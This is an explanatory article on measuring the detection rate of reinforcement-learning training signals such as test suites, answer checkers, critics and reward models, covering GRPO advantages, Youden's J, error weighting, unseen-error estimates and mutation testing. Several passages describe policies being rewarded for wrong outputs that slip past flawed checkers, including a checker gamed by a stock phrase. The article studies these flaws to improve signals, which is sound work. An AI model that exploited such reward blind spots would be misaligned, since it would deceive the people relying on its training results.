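# Measuring how much of the error space a training signal can detect

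## What does it mean for a training signal to detect an error?

The detection rate of a training signal is the share of possible errors that the signal marks down. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several outputs for a prompt. The *training signal* scores them, and training adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signal can come from a suite of tests that runs the policy's code, a checker that compares its final answer with an answer key, a *critic* (a second model that writes criticism of an output), a *reward model* (a model whose numerical scores stand in for human judgement), or a human rater.

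All of these signals make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, that a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A broken program can also pass a suite of three tests. Identifying these mistakes requires an *oracle*, a trusted judgement of whether an output is correct, such as an expert's review or a far larger set of tests. Oracles usually cost too much to run on everything a policy writes during training, so the policy learns from the cheaper signal, and training cannot correct an error that the signal doesn't penalize. It is therefore useful to measure the detection rate before training, when the signal can still be repaired.

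### From scores to updates

A score by itself gives training nothing to go on. A 0.7 might be excellent on a very hard question and poor on an easy one, as Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, explains, so the update needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected score. (The literature calls that network a critic too, but it writes no criticism.) *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper baseline with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which a great deal of later work uses. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the group's average:

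$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ scores in the group, and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of output $i$. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in output $i$ gets this same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, and a cap limits how far one step can go.

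The advantage formula uses only the scores, not whether the answers are correct. Only differences between scores within the group matter, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common shift or scale. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and two universities, scores right answers 1 and wrong answers −1, which produces the same advantages as scoring them 1 and 0.

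When the scores are all ones and zeros, the formula simplifies. If $p$ is the share of the group that the signal accepts, each accepted output gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each rejected one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026, *When Right Meets Wrong*).

### Eight outputs

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task. Two are correct. Six are wrong, and the tests catch three of those and miss the other three. The rewards are therefore five ones and three zeros. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.484, so every accepted program gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77, and every rejected one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29. (Code that divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ in the standard deviation gives slightly smaller numbers in the same proportions.)

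If better tests catch all six, the rewards become two ones and six zeros, and the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.433.

| Programs | Advantage when the tests miss three errors | Advantage when the tests catch all six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 wrong, caught by both sets of tests | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| 3 wrong, caught only by the better tests | +0.77 | −0.58 |

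With the weaker tests, the incorrect programs that pass get the same advantage as the correct ones, so three of the five programs that training reinforces are wrong. These missed errors also raise the group's average reward, which cuts the push towards each correct program to less than half of what it would have been if the tests had caught them.

The average over all six wrong programs is still negative, about −0.26. Training therefore discourages wrong programs as a class, but it encourages three of the six, which someone looking only at the average would miss.

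Whether those three keep their reward depends on the kind of mistake the signal makes. A test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time the policy writes it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as a standing reward for a specific wrong program, and contrasts it with the random verdict flips that many studies of noisy rewards assume. A random flip may reward a wrong program in one group and penalise it in the next. A *systematic error* of the signal depends on some property of the output, so it recurs whenever an output has that property.

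### What counts as detecting an error

A **pass/fail verdict** detects an error if it fails the output that contains the error. If the reward requires every test to pass, one failing test is enough.

A signal that gives a **numerical score** detects an error if it scores the flawed version of an output lower than the sound version. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 to a proof with a missing step. If the complete proof also gets 0.3, the model has not detected the missing step, even though 0.3 may look low. A test suite is also a signal of this type when the reward is the fraction of tests passed.

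This is a weak requirement. *DeepSeekMath* stresses that GRPO reinforces and penalises responses according to the size of their scores, so a small deduction has a small effect. If a flaw lowers the score by 0.05 and the scores in the group have a standard deviation of 0.5 for unrelated reasons, the flawed response's advantage is 0.1 lower than that of the same response without the flaw. Both may still score above the group's average, and training then reinforces both. A study of a numerical signal should therefore report the size of the deductions as well as the share of flaws that produced one.

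A **written criticism** must name the flaw to detect an error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a critic trained at OpenAI to review code. One of the paper's measures, critique-bug inclusion, records whether a criticism caught a particular bug specified in advance. In one example, a function should open files only inside a certain directory, but it checks only whether the file's path starts with the directory's name, so it also accepts files from another directory whose name begins the same way. A criticism of that function's variable names would be negative, and possibly fair, but it would not detect the bug.

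Evaluations use different criteria to decide whether a remark identifies a flaw. *VeriPhy* (2026), which evaluates a critic of physical flaws in video clips, has a judge compare the critic's sentences with a human annotator's and label each pair a full match, a partial match or no match. Each of the critic's findings can count towards only one flaw, so a single vague complaint cannot count as detecting several. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models that handle both images and text object to flawed inputs, requires the model to say explicitly that something is wrong. A model that corrects the mistake without mentioning it gets no credit.

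A criticism affects the reward only if a rater who reads it, or a model that turns it into a verdict, lowers the score. A rater may ignore a valid criticism or spot a flaw that the critic missed, so the reward's detection rate can be lower or higher than the critic's. Human raters can fit any of the three definitions, depending on whether they give a verdict, a number or a comment.

For raters and critics, detection may also vary from one attempt to the next. McAleese and colleagues had people insert bugs and asked them to verify that a critic missed each one in at least one of three samples. This condition makes sense only if the same critic can catch a bug in one sample and miss it in another. Such a signal detects a given error with some probability, and its detection rate is the average of those probabilities across errors.

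### The rates

For pass/fail signals there are four possible outcomes.

| | Signal accepts | Signal rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | false acceptance | detection |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the signal accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. In the example with the weaker tests, the false acceptance rate is 3/6 (50%) and the false rejection rate is 0/2 (0%).

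The *detection rate* requires a set of errors to count over, the *error space*, and a weight $w_e$ for each error $e$ in it:

$$D = \frac{\sum_e w_e\, d_e}{\sum_e w_e}$$

where $d_e$ is 1 if the signal marks the error down and 0 if it doesn't (or the probability of a markdown, if the signal varies). For a pass/fail signal, $D$ is one minus the false acceptance rate over the same errors with the same weights. With equal weights the weaker tests have a detection rate of 50%.

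The false acceptance rate differs from the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong, which is 3/5, or 60%, in the example. Suppose a better policy writes six correct programs and two wrong ones, and the tests again accept half of the wrong ones. Then only one of the seven accepted programs is wrong, about 14%. This share fell because the policy improved, while the tests stayed the same and their false acceptance rate is still 50%.

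*Youden's J* combines the two error rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarises how well a checker separates good outputs from bad using Youden's index (J), which it traces to a 1950 paper. J is the chance that the signal accepts a correct output minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect signal has a J of 1. At 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below 0 the signal accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Rad and colleagues tie the direction of learning to the sign of J. The weaker tests have a J of 0.5.

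With rewards of 1 and 0, J is also the difference between the average reward of a correct output and that of a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a linear formula in which the expected reward is the false acceptance rate, plus J if the output is correct. The derivation assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance. The paper acknowledges that real verifiers break this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely. The eight programs also break it if the tests are deterministic, because three of the six wrong programs then always pass and the other three never do, so J is correct as an average over the six but does not describe any one of them.

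All of these rates depend on the oracle's definition of "correct". Gupta and Joshi give the example of a policy that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Accepting that answer is a false acceptance if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is right answers.

### Two meanings of "positive"

The sources use other names for these quantities, and those names conflict. In work on verifiers, "positive" means that the verifier accepted the output, but in work on critics and other error detectors, it usually means that the detector reported an error. For example, *Adjudicator* (2025), a system that looks for wrong labels in datasets, defines a true positive as an error it correctly flagged and a false positive as a correct label it flagged by mistake.

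| Plain term | In work on verifiers | In work on critics |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | true negative rate | recall, or true positive rate |
| False acceptance | false positive | false negative |
| False rejection | false negative | false positive |

The meaning of "recall" can also reverse between critics and answer checkers. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) defines a critic's recall as the share of true errors it identifies. For an answer checker, recall normally means the share of correct answers accepted. A recall of 0.86 therefore means that a critic misses 14% of errors, but that a checker rejects 14% of correct answers, which leaves the checker's detection rate unknown. J is the same under both conventions.

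### Why a perfect detection rate can be worthless

A signal that rejects everything detects every error. Its false acceptance rate is 0%, its false rejection rate is 100%, and its J is 0. Under GRPO it gives the eight programs eight zeros. The mean is zero, every score equals the mean, and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

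Verma reports a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. A signal that rejects every output would have produced the same rewards. *DAPO* discards groups of outputs that all get the same score and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of prompts whose outputs get different scores. The method would never fill that batch if the signal rejected every output.

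Less extreme cases are harder to spot. A signal that accepts or rejects by coin toss has a detection rate of 50%, the same as the weaker tests in the example, but its J is 0, compared with 0.5 for those tests. McAleese and colleagues found that longer criticisms cover more of the real problems but are also more likely to include nitpicks and invented bugs. If every item in an evaluation contains a flaw, the evaluation cannot show how often a signal flags flawless items. All 149 clips in *VeriPhy*'s core set have at least one flaw, so a critic that flagged everything would score perfect recall. The study therefore also reports how often the problems the critic reports are real.

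A cleaner remedy is to test each flawed item alongside a matching item without the flaw. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations, ran 11 models on 400 such pairs. The models detected the faulty premise in 49.45% of the 4,400 flawed cases and objected to only 0.55% of the sound ones, which gives a J of about 0.49. Because they so rarely objected to sound requests, indiscriminate objection does not explain the errors they detected.

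### Where known errors come from

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing the total number of errors, which nobody knows for ordinary outputs. *To Err Is Human* (2025) faced this problem when evaluating an AI checker on published AI papers. Human annotators could inspect the 316 potential mistakes the checker flagged in 60 papers to find out how many were real, but this would not reveal the mistakes it missed. The researchers therefore inserted errors into several papers and counted how many of them the checker flagged, excluding any mistakes already in the papers.

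There are three ways to obtain known errors. The first is to change something correct by a mechanical rule, as with *mutants*, which are copies of a correct program with one small deliberate change each. The second is to have a person or a model insert a flaw into an otherwise good output. McAleese and colleagues, for example, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The third is to collect a model's ordinary outputs and use an oracle to identify the wrong ones. Zhang did this by sampling 16 solutions per task from the policy before training and flagging those that passed the task's original tests (about three on average) but failed a larger suite of about a hundred.

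When an error is made by changing a correct output or planting a mistake in it, the original is still available, so one can measure false rejections on it and check whether a numerical score drops after the change. The error is also known, provided the change really broke something. Collected outputs contain the policy's own mistakes, but they have no correct version to compare with, so deciding which outputs are wrong depends entirely on the oracle. Zhang later examined the programs that the original tests had rewarded during training but the larger suite rejected, and found that only about half were actually wrong.

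## Which errors should be counted, and how much should each one weigh?

A detection rate is a weighted average over errors, so it depends on which errors are included and how much each one counts. Experiments can measure $d_e$, the chance that the signal catches a given error $e$, but the evaluator has to choose the list of errors and the weights $w_e$. Two people can test the same signal correctly and report very different detection rates, so a figure such as "75%" can't be interpreted without the error space and weights used to compute it.

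### One test suite, three detection rates

Suppose a policy writes code, and an oracle has sorted its wrong programs into four types. Severity is a judgement of how much harm one of these programs does if somebody uses it, with an ordinary logic mistake set at 1.

| Error type | Share of wrong programs | Chance that the tests catch it | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic mistake | 60% | 95% | 1 |
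| Mishandled edge case | 25% | 40% | 2 |
| Far too slow | 10% | 80% | 1 |
| Security hole | 5% | 0% | 20 |

With equal weights, the detection rate is the average of the four catch rates, (95 + 40 + 80 + 0)/4, or 54%. Weighting each type by its share of the wrong programs gives 0.60 × 95 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 0, or 75%. Multiplying each share by the type's severity gives weights of 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 and 1.00. Security holes then carry almost half the total weight, and the rate drops to 0.85/2.20, or 39%.

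The 54% measures how well the tests cover the list of error types. The 75% is the chance that the tests catch the next wrong program the policy writes. If harm adds up across wrong programs, the 39% is the share of their potential harm that the tests catch.

The weights also affect which repair looks worthwhile. Suppose an engineer has time either to raise the catch rate for logic mistakes from 95% to 100% or to raise the catch rate for security holes from 0% to 60%. With frequency weights, both repairs add 3 points to the detection rate. With equal weights, the logic repair adds about 1 point and the security repair adds 15. When the weights are frequency times severity, the gains are about 1 point for the logic repair and 27 for the security repair.

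### What counts as one error?

The simplest unit to count is a wrong output. This fits GRPO, which gives each output a single advantage however many mistakes it contains. But counting outputs can hide errors that the training signal doesn't detect. If a program has both a logic mistake and a security hole, and the tests detect only the logic mistake, the program still counts as caught. Once the policy stops making the logic mistake, programs with the same security hole will pass.

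Counting distinct faults would expose that blind spot, but it is hard to define a single fault. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that programmers usually identify a fault by the change that fixed it, and that many other changes would have had the same effect. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore end up with different sets of faults. Omissions are especially difficult because reasonable programmers disagree about how to supply what is missing. The paper instead uses *failure regions*, which are sets of failing inputs that a single change to the program fixes. Mutants and planted errors mostly avoid the problem because the change is known, although some mutants behave exactly like the original program and others duplicate each other.

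Error types are easier to work with, but their boundaries are a matter of taste, and weighting every type equally makes the result depend on those boundaries. If the auditor splits "ordinary logic mistake" into three types, each with a catch rate of 95%, the equal-weighted detection rate rises from 54% to 68%. The frequency-weighted rate stays at 75%, because the three new types together still account for 60% of errors.

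Another option is to compute a rate for each task and then average those rates. A task with two wrong outputs then counts as much as one with two hundred, which makes sense if the aim is to find out how many tasks need better tests. The choice can make a large difference. In Zhang's audit of rewarded programs that a stricter test suite rejected, 48% of all the programs were truly wrong, but the average of the per-task rates was 81%.

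### Frequency weights and the case against them

Software engineers have long weighted faults by use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to work out an *operational profile*, a list of the functions people will use in a system, with the probability of each. In a telephone service example, Musa (1999) gives answered voice calls without a pager a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15. Testers who choose their tests in these proportions tend to find first the failures that users would meet most often.

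For a training signal, the relevant profile depends on the policy instead of the users. It is how often the policy produces each kind of wrong output on the training prompts, and an auditor can estimate it by sampling. Users' requests after release may lead to a different profile, so a signal that detects 75% of errors on the training prompts could detect a much smaller share of the errors users would encounter.

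Frankl and colleagues give the main argument for frequency weights. They compare *operational testing*, which imitates expected use, with *debug testing*, which looks for bugs wherever the tester suspects them. They measure how reliable the program is after programmers fix every failure the tests found. Debug testing can find more bugs than operational testing and still leave the program less reliable, if those bugs would rarely have caused a failure in use. In some cases in their mathematical models, debug testing produces the more reliable program, so they do not recommend one method for everything.

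The opposing approach is *partition testing*, which divides the possible inputs into classes and takes tests from every class, including rare ones. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) find it little better than random testing unless the classes are narrow and aimed at likely failures, and they argue that passing such tests gives little reason to trust a program in daily use. But they consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that nobody discovers them until it is too late.

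A random sample of wrong programs can miss rare kinds of error. If security holes make up 5% of wrong programs, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. If they make up 0.1%, even a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none.

One example from each class is enough only if every class is what Hamlet and Taylor call *homogeneous*, meaning that the program either succeeds on every input in the class or fails on every one. The same applies to error types. The tests catch 40% of the mishandled edge cases, so an auditor who tried one example would wrongly conclude that they catch all of them or none.

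The number of examples to collect and the weight to give them are separate decisions. An auditor can collect 50 examples of each type, which gives a usable catch rate for security holes, and then weight the four catch rates by 60, 25, 10 and 5%. *Proportional Sampling Strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews a proof that, under certain conditions, sampling each class in proportion to its size is the only form of partition testing that outperforms random testing wherever the failures are. Collecting extra examples of a rare type gives up that guarantee, and seems worthwhile mainly when there is a particular reason to worry about that type.

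One could also report the lowest catch rate on the list instead of the average. In the example, it is 0%. This figure is sensible for a short list of errors that must never get through, but nearly useless for a long list, because almost any signal will miss something on it.

### Severity weights

Frequency weights treat all wrong outputs as equally bad. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) acknowledge that their own estimate does this. It counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch that reaches as many users.

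Musa handled severity with a table that limits how often a failure may happen according to its cost. The table, reproduced in slides from a software course at the Rochester Institute of Technology, allows a failure that would cost $1,000 once in a thousand hours of operation. It allows one that would kill one or two people, or cost about $1 million, once in a million hours. Cost times frequency is about a dollar an hour in both cases, so the table in effect weights failures by their cost.

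The weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. *Software Reliability Theory* notes that the definitions of levels such as catastrophic, major and minor vary from system to system. In the example, the security hole has a severity of 20. With the same tests and programs, a severity of 5 would make the detection rate 59%, and a severity of 100 would make it 14%. Reporting each level separately is often clearer, as Frankl and colleagues suggest for their own analysis. For example, an evaluator can report that the tests catch no security holes without deciding how many slow programs are as bad as one security hole.

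Severity weights also describe harm, which an ordinary pass/fail reward does not measure. Such a reward penalises a program with a security hole no more than a slow one. The 39% is therefore a reason to care about what the tests miss, but it does not help predict how fast training will remove each type of error.

### Errors that nobody listed

An error missing from the list has a weight of zero, however common or harmful it is, and an output can be wrong in endless ways. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for test suites. Nobody can know how many faults in a program remain unfound, so developers use proxies, such as the share of the code that the tests run or the share of mutants that they detect.

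A detection rate is therefore relative to a list of errors or to a process that produces them, such as sampling a given policy on a given set of prompts. With a sampling process, one can at least estimate what share of the errors it produces would be new.

The usual way to estimate the chance that the next wrong output belongs to an unseen type is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing. An auditor sorts $N$ wrong outputs into types, counts the number of types, $s$, that appear exactly once, and calculates $s/N$. If 200 wrong outputs include six such types, the estimate is 3%.

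We can see why this works by setting aside one of the 200 outputs at random. Its type is absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the six types that appear once, which has a 6/200 chance. So someone who had seen the other 199 outputs would find this one's type new 3% of the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates the known guarantees for independent samples. On average, the estimate is too high by between 0 and $1/N$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, its distance from the true value is no more than

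$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 95% confidence and 200 outputs, this comes to 36 percentage points, which is too large to make an estimate of 3% useful. With 10,000 outputs, it is still 5 points. The formula holds for every possible mix of types, so the typical error is smaller, but a small audit still can't establish that few types remain unseen.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect. I think that label is too strong for a single audit, because the estimate is conservative only on average.

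In a simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 user encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of the samples.

The method also assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed source. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically, by treating kinds of program behaviour as species. Many fuzzers choose new inputs based on earlier ones, so their draws are not independent. In trials on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, the estimates still grew more accurate as inputs accumulated. The method also needs repeat counts. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, where most defects appear once however many people ran into them. An auditor who deletes duplicate errors from a sample loses the same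 information.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a new type. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a related upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure. The bound stays valid when testers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as it is low enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, where a language model described the failures and a clustering method sorted them into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance was below 10%. They would have needed fewer with a handful of broad types, and if every failure counted as unique, the chance would never fall.

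*Capture–recapture* methods estimate how many types of error remain unseen, not how often they occur. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 types of error, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the first reviewer also found two thirds of all types, there are 30 in total, including five that neither reviewer found. This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all types are equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The count is also a poor measure of risk, because the five unseen types could all be rare or could include a common one.

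An estimate of how often unseen error types occur can put limits on a detection rate. If they make up 3% of wrong programs in the example, the frequency-weighted rate lies between 73% (if the tests miss all of them) and 76% (if the tests catch all of them). Weighting by severity can make this range much wider. If the unseen errors were 200 times as harmful as a logic mistake, the severity-weighted rate could be anywhere from 10% to 84%. Li and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to show up in the sample could do unlimited damage.

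### How training changes the weights

Frequency weights describe the policy as it was when the auditor sampled it. Training then changes the policy, and tends to remove the errors that the signal catches and leave the rest. Suppose there are 100 wrong programs in the proportions of the table, and training removes exactly the share of each type that the tests catch. That leaves 3 logic mistakes, 15 edge cases, 2 slow programs and 5 security holes. Their shares are now 12, 60, 8 and 20%, and the frequency-weighted detection rate has dropped from 75% to 42% even though the tests have not changed.

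Real training can go further, because it also reinforces errors that pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, the checker's false acceptance rate had risen to nearly 1. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above or only those below the right answer. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate, but the models ended up worse, so choosing between the two checkers by their initial detection rates would have led to the wrong choice.

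For a training signal, then, it would be better to weight each error by how common training is likely to make it. These weights have to be forecast, and the forecast could count detection twice. Whether an error spreads depends partly on whether the signal catches it, which $d_e$ already measures. To avoid this, each weight could reflect how common the error would become if the signal rewarded it.

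Egashira and colleagues offer some guidance on what such a forecast should use. In some of their experiments, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen three-token phrase. Whether the phrase became more common depended on how common it was before training and on its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would have received from a perfect checker. This is positive if the phrase tends to appear in correct answers. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common, because the policy learned them along with correct answers, while rare phrases with a negative one faded away. Weighting by frequency would have treated both kinds alike. But the experiments used a single arithmetic task and phrases drawn from those that appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's outputs, so the results don't provide a formula for weighting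 much rarer errors in other work.

*Importance weighting* can correct for some of the change by multiplying the weight of each error in the original sample by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. In the example, the ratios are 0.2, 2.4, 0.8 and 4. Applying them to the original audit gives the new rate of 42% without another round of tests.

Nobody knows these ratios before training. Li and colleagues use importance weighting when the system stays the same but testers give it a different mix of tasks from the one that users will. Their method requires the ratio to be known and to stay below a fixed limit, which testers can ensure by always drawing some tasks from the users' mix. This remedy is not available in training, because the tasks stay the same and the policy's answers change.

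Once a new version of the policy exists, one can form the ratios using its probability of writing each output in the original sample. For long outputs, the ratios become extreme. If the new policy makes every token of a 300-token program just 1% more likely, the program becomes about 20 times as likely, and a few such programs can dominate the average.

Reweighting also cannot recover an error that never appeared in the original sample, since there is nothing to multiply. Ratios for whole types cannot correct for changes within a type either. If the tests caught 40% of the old policy's edge-case mistakes, using these ratios means assuming they will catch 40% of the new policy's, but training favours the mistakes that pass. Measuring how far the catch rate has moved requires a new sample from the changed policy and new judgements from the oracle.

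## How is a mutation score computed for the tests that give the reward?

Mutation testing makes errors mechanically, so it needs no oracle to identify them, and they don't go out of date as the policy changes, as a sample of the policy's own errors would. The auditor makes altered copies, called mutants, of a program known to be correct and counts how many of them the tests catch. Software engineers developed the method in the 1970s to judge tests people had written for their own programs. The calculation is the same for tests that reward a policy, as long as each task comes with a correct solution.

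### The procedure

1. Take a correct solution to the task and run the tests on it. If one fails, that test is wrong and would make the reward reject correct programs, so repair or remove it.
2. Apply *mutation operators*, which are rules for making small changes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, use operators that swap arithmetic signs, shift comparisons (`<` becomes `<=`), exchange `and` for `or`, and alter constants, among others. Each change produces one mutant.
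3. Run the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has *killed* that mutant. Some mutants loop forever, so testers set a time limit and count a timeout as a kill.
4. Examine the survivors and discard any *equivalent mutants*, which give the same result as the original on every possible input.
5. Divide the number of mutants killed by the number that remain.

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

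If a suite kills 72 of 100 mutants and 10 of the survivors turn out to be equivalent, the score is 72/90, or 80%.

The mutation score is a detection rate whose error space is the set of non-equivalent mutants, weighted equally. It applies directly when the reward requires every test to pass. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a mutant that fails one test out of 20 still gets 0.95, so the auditor should also record how many tests each mutant fails.

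### Three mutants of a small function

The course notes *Lecture 2* illustrate the method with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
min(a, b):
    if a < b: return a
    return b
```

One mutant changes `a < b` to `a > b`. Another changes it to `a <= b`. A third deletes the `if` line, so the function always returns `b`. The table gives the result of each version on three inputs.

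| Input | Correct program | `a > b` | `a <= b` | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2) | 1 | 2 (killed) | 1 | 2 (killed) |
| min(2, 1) | 1 | 2 (killed) | 1 | 1 |
| min(5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No input can kill the mutant `a <= b`. It takes a different path from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number. It is therefore an equivalent mutant, and the score counts only the other two.

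A suite containing only min(2, 1) kills one of the two mutants and scores 50%. The surviving mutant shows that the suite lacks a test in which `a` is the smaller number. A suite containing only min(1, 2) kills both and scores 100%, but a program that always returns `a` would pass it, as would one that always returns 1. A larger set of operators might have produced the mutant that always returns `a`, which would have lowered the suite's score.

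### The two assumptions behind the method

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) gives two reasons to expect such small changes to be informative. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programmers write programs that are correct or nearly correct, so their mistakes resemble small edits to a correct program. The *coupling effect* holds that tests that catch simple errors also tend to catch complex ones.

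Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state this more formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let $\Phi$ be the set of programs close to the one under test, and let $\mu$ be its mutants, a small subset of $\Phi$. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either the program under test or some program in $\Phi$ is correct. The coupling effect is that tests that distinguish the program from everything in $\mu$ also distinguish it from everything in $\Phi$. When the tests give a reward, the known program is the correct reference solution and the policy writes the programs under test, so the hypothesis becomes a claim that the policy's wrong programs are all close to the reference solution.

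Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very restricted kinds of program, but they also found a case where it fails. A correct program receives the answers to four yes/no questions and acts if the first and third answers match. A wrong program acts if the second and fourth match. Eight tests kill every mutant of the correct program, yet the wrong program passes all eight, though it is wrong on half of the 16 possible inputs. This is the kind of wrong program that concerns us here, because it is internally tidy but based on the wrong idea. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) report in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that studies of ordinary software have mostly supported the coupling effect.

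The evidence on competent programmers is more mixed. Stein and colleagues took 397 bugs from five Java projects and looked for chains of mutations that would turn the repaired code back into the buggy code. They concluded that programmers write nearly correct code, but the usual operators cannot reliably recreate their bugs, mainly because no operator adds new method calls or blocks of code.

The hypothesis is harder to defend for a policy, which may choose the wrong algorithm. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, and the policy's program always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, this gives the right answer every time. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. A suite that uses only the first set of coins can't detect this error, however high its mutation score.

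Many wrong algorithms are easy to catch because they fail on most inputs, so almost any suite contains an input that exposes them. The dangerous ones agree with the correct algorithm on every input the tests use. Tests may also miss a brute-force solution that gives correct answers but takes hours. Small edits to a fast program rarely turn it into a brute-force one, so a suite can kill nearly all the mutants without containing an input large enough to expose a slow program.

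Mutating several correct solutions that use different algorithms would widen the error space a little, but every program in it would still be close to a correct one. An auditor who is worried about wrong algorithms therefore has to write programs that use them or collect such programs from the policy.

### Equivalent mutants

The equivalent mutant of `min` is easy to recognise, but in general no algorithm can decide whether two programs always behave alike. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that adds one to a counter and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" has no effect, but only because the counter can't skip 10.

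Checking survivors by hand is slow. *Cerebro* (Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues, 2021) simulated a tester of C programs who chose mutants at random, and about 56% of the mutants the tester would have had to analyse were equivalent.

Researchers who compare parts of a test suite with the whole often treat every mutant that the whole suite fails to kill as equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes classified between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants in each of their five programs as equivalent this way. This method is useless for auditing a reward, because the whole suite then scores 100% by definition. An auditor can instead run the surviving mutants against a much larger suite and inspect by hand only those that survive again.

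Leaving equivalent mutants in the denominator makes a suite look worse than it is. The test min(1, 2) would score 67% instead of 100%. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid creating equivalent mutants but divide by all the mutants their tool makes, so a perfect suite might still score below 100%.

### Redundant mutants

Redundant mutants, by contrast, usually raise the score. In the `min` example, any test that kills the deleted-branch mutant also kills `a > b`, because it must use an `a` smaller than `b`. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the deleted-branch mutant *subsumes* the other. A tester who has killed the deleted-branch mutant learns nothing more from killing `a > b`, but `a > b` still counts in the score. Without it, the suite containing only `min(2, 1)` would score 0% instead of 50%.

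Garg and colleagues give a larger example, a function that returns the greatest of three numbers. Two of its 11 mutants are equivalent, and any set of tests that kills a particular three of the other nine kills all nine. The single test max(1, 2, 0) kills six of the nine (67%) but only one of those three (33%).

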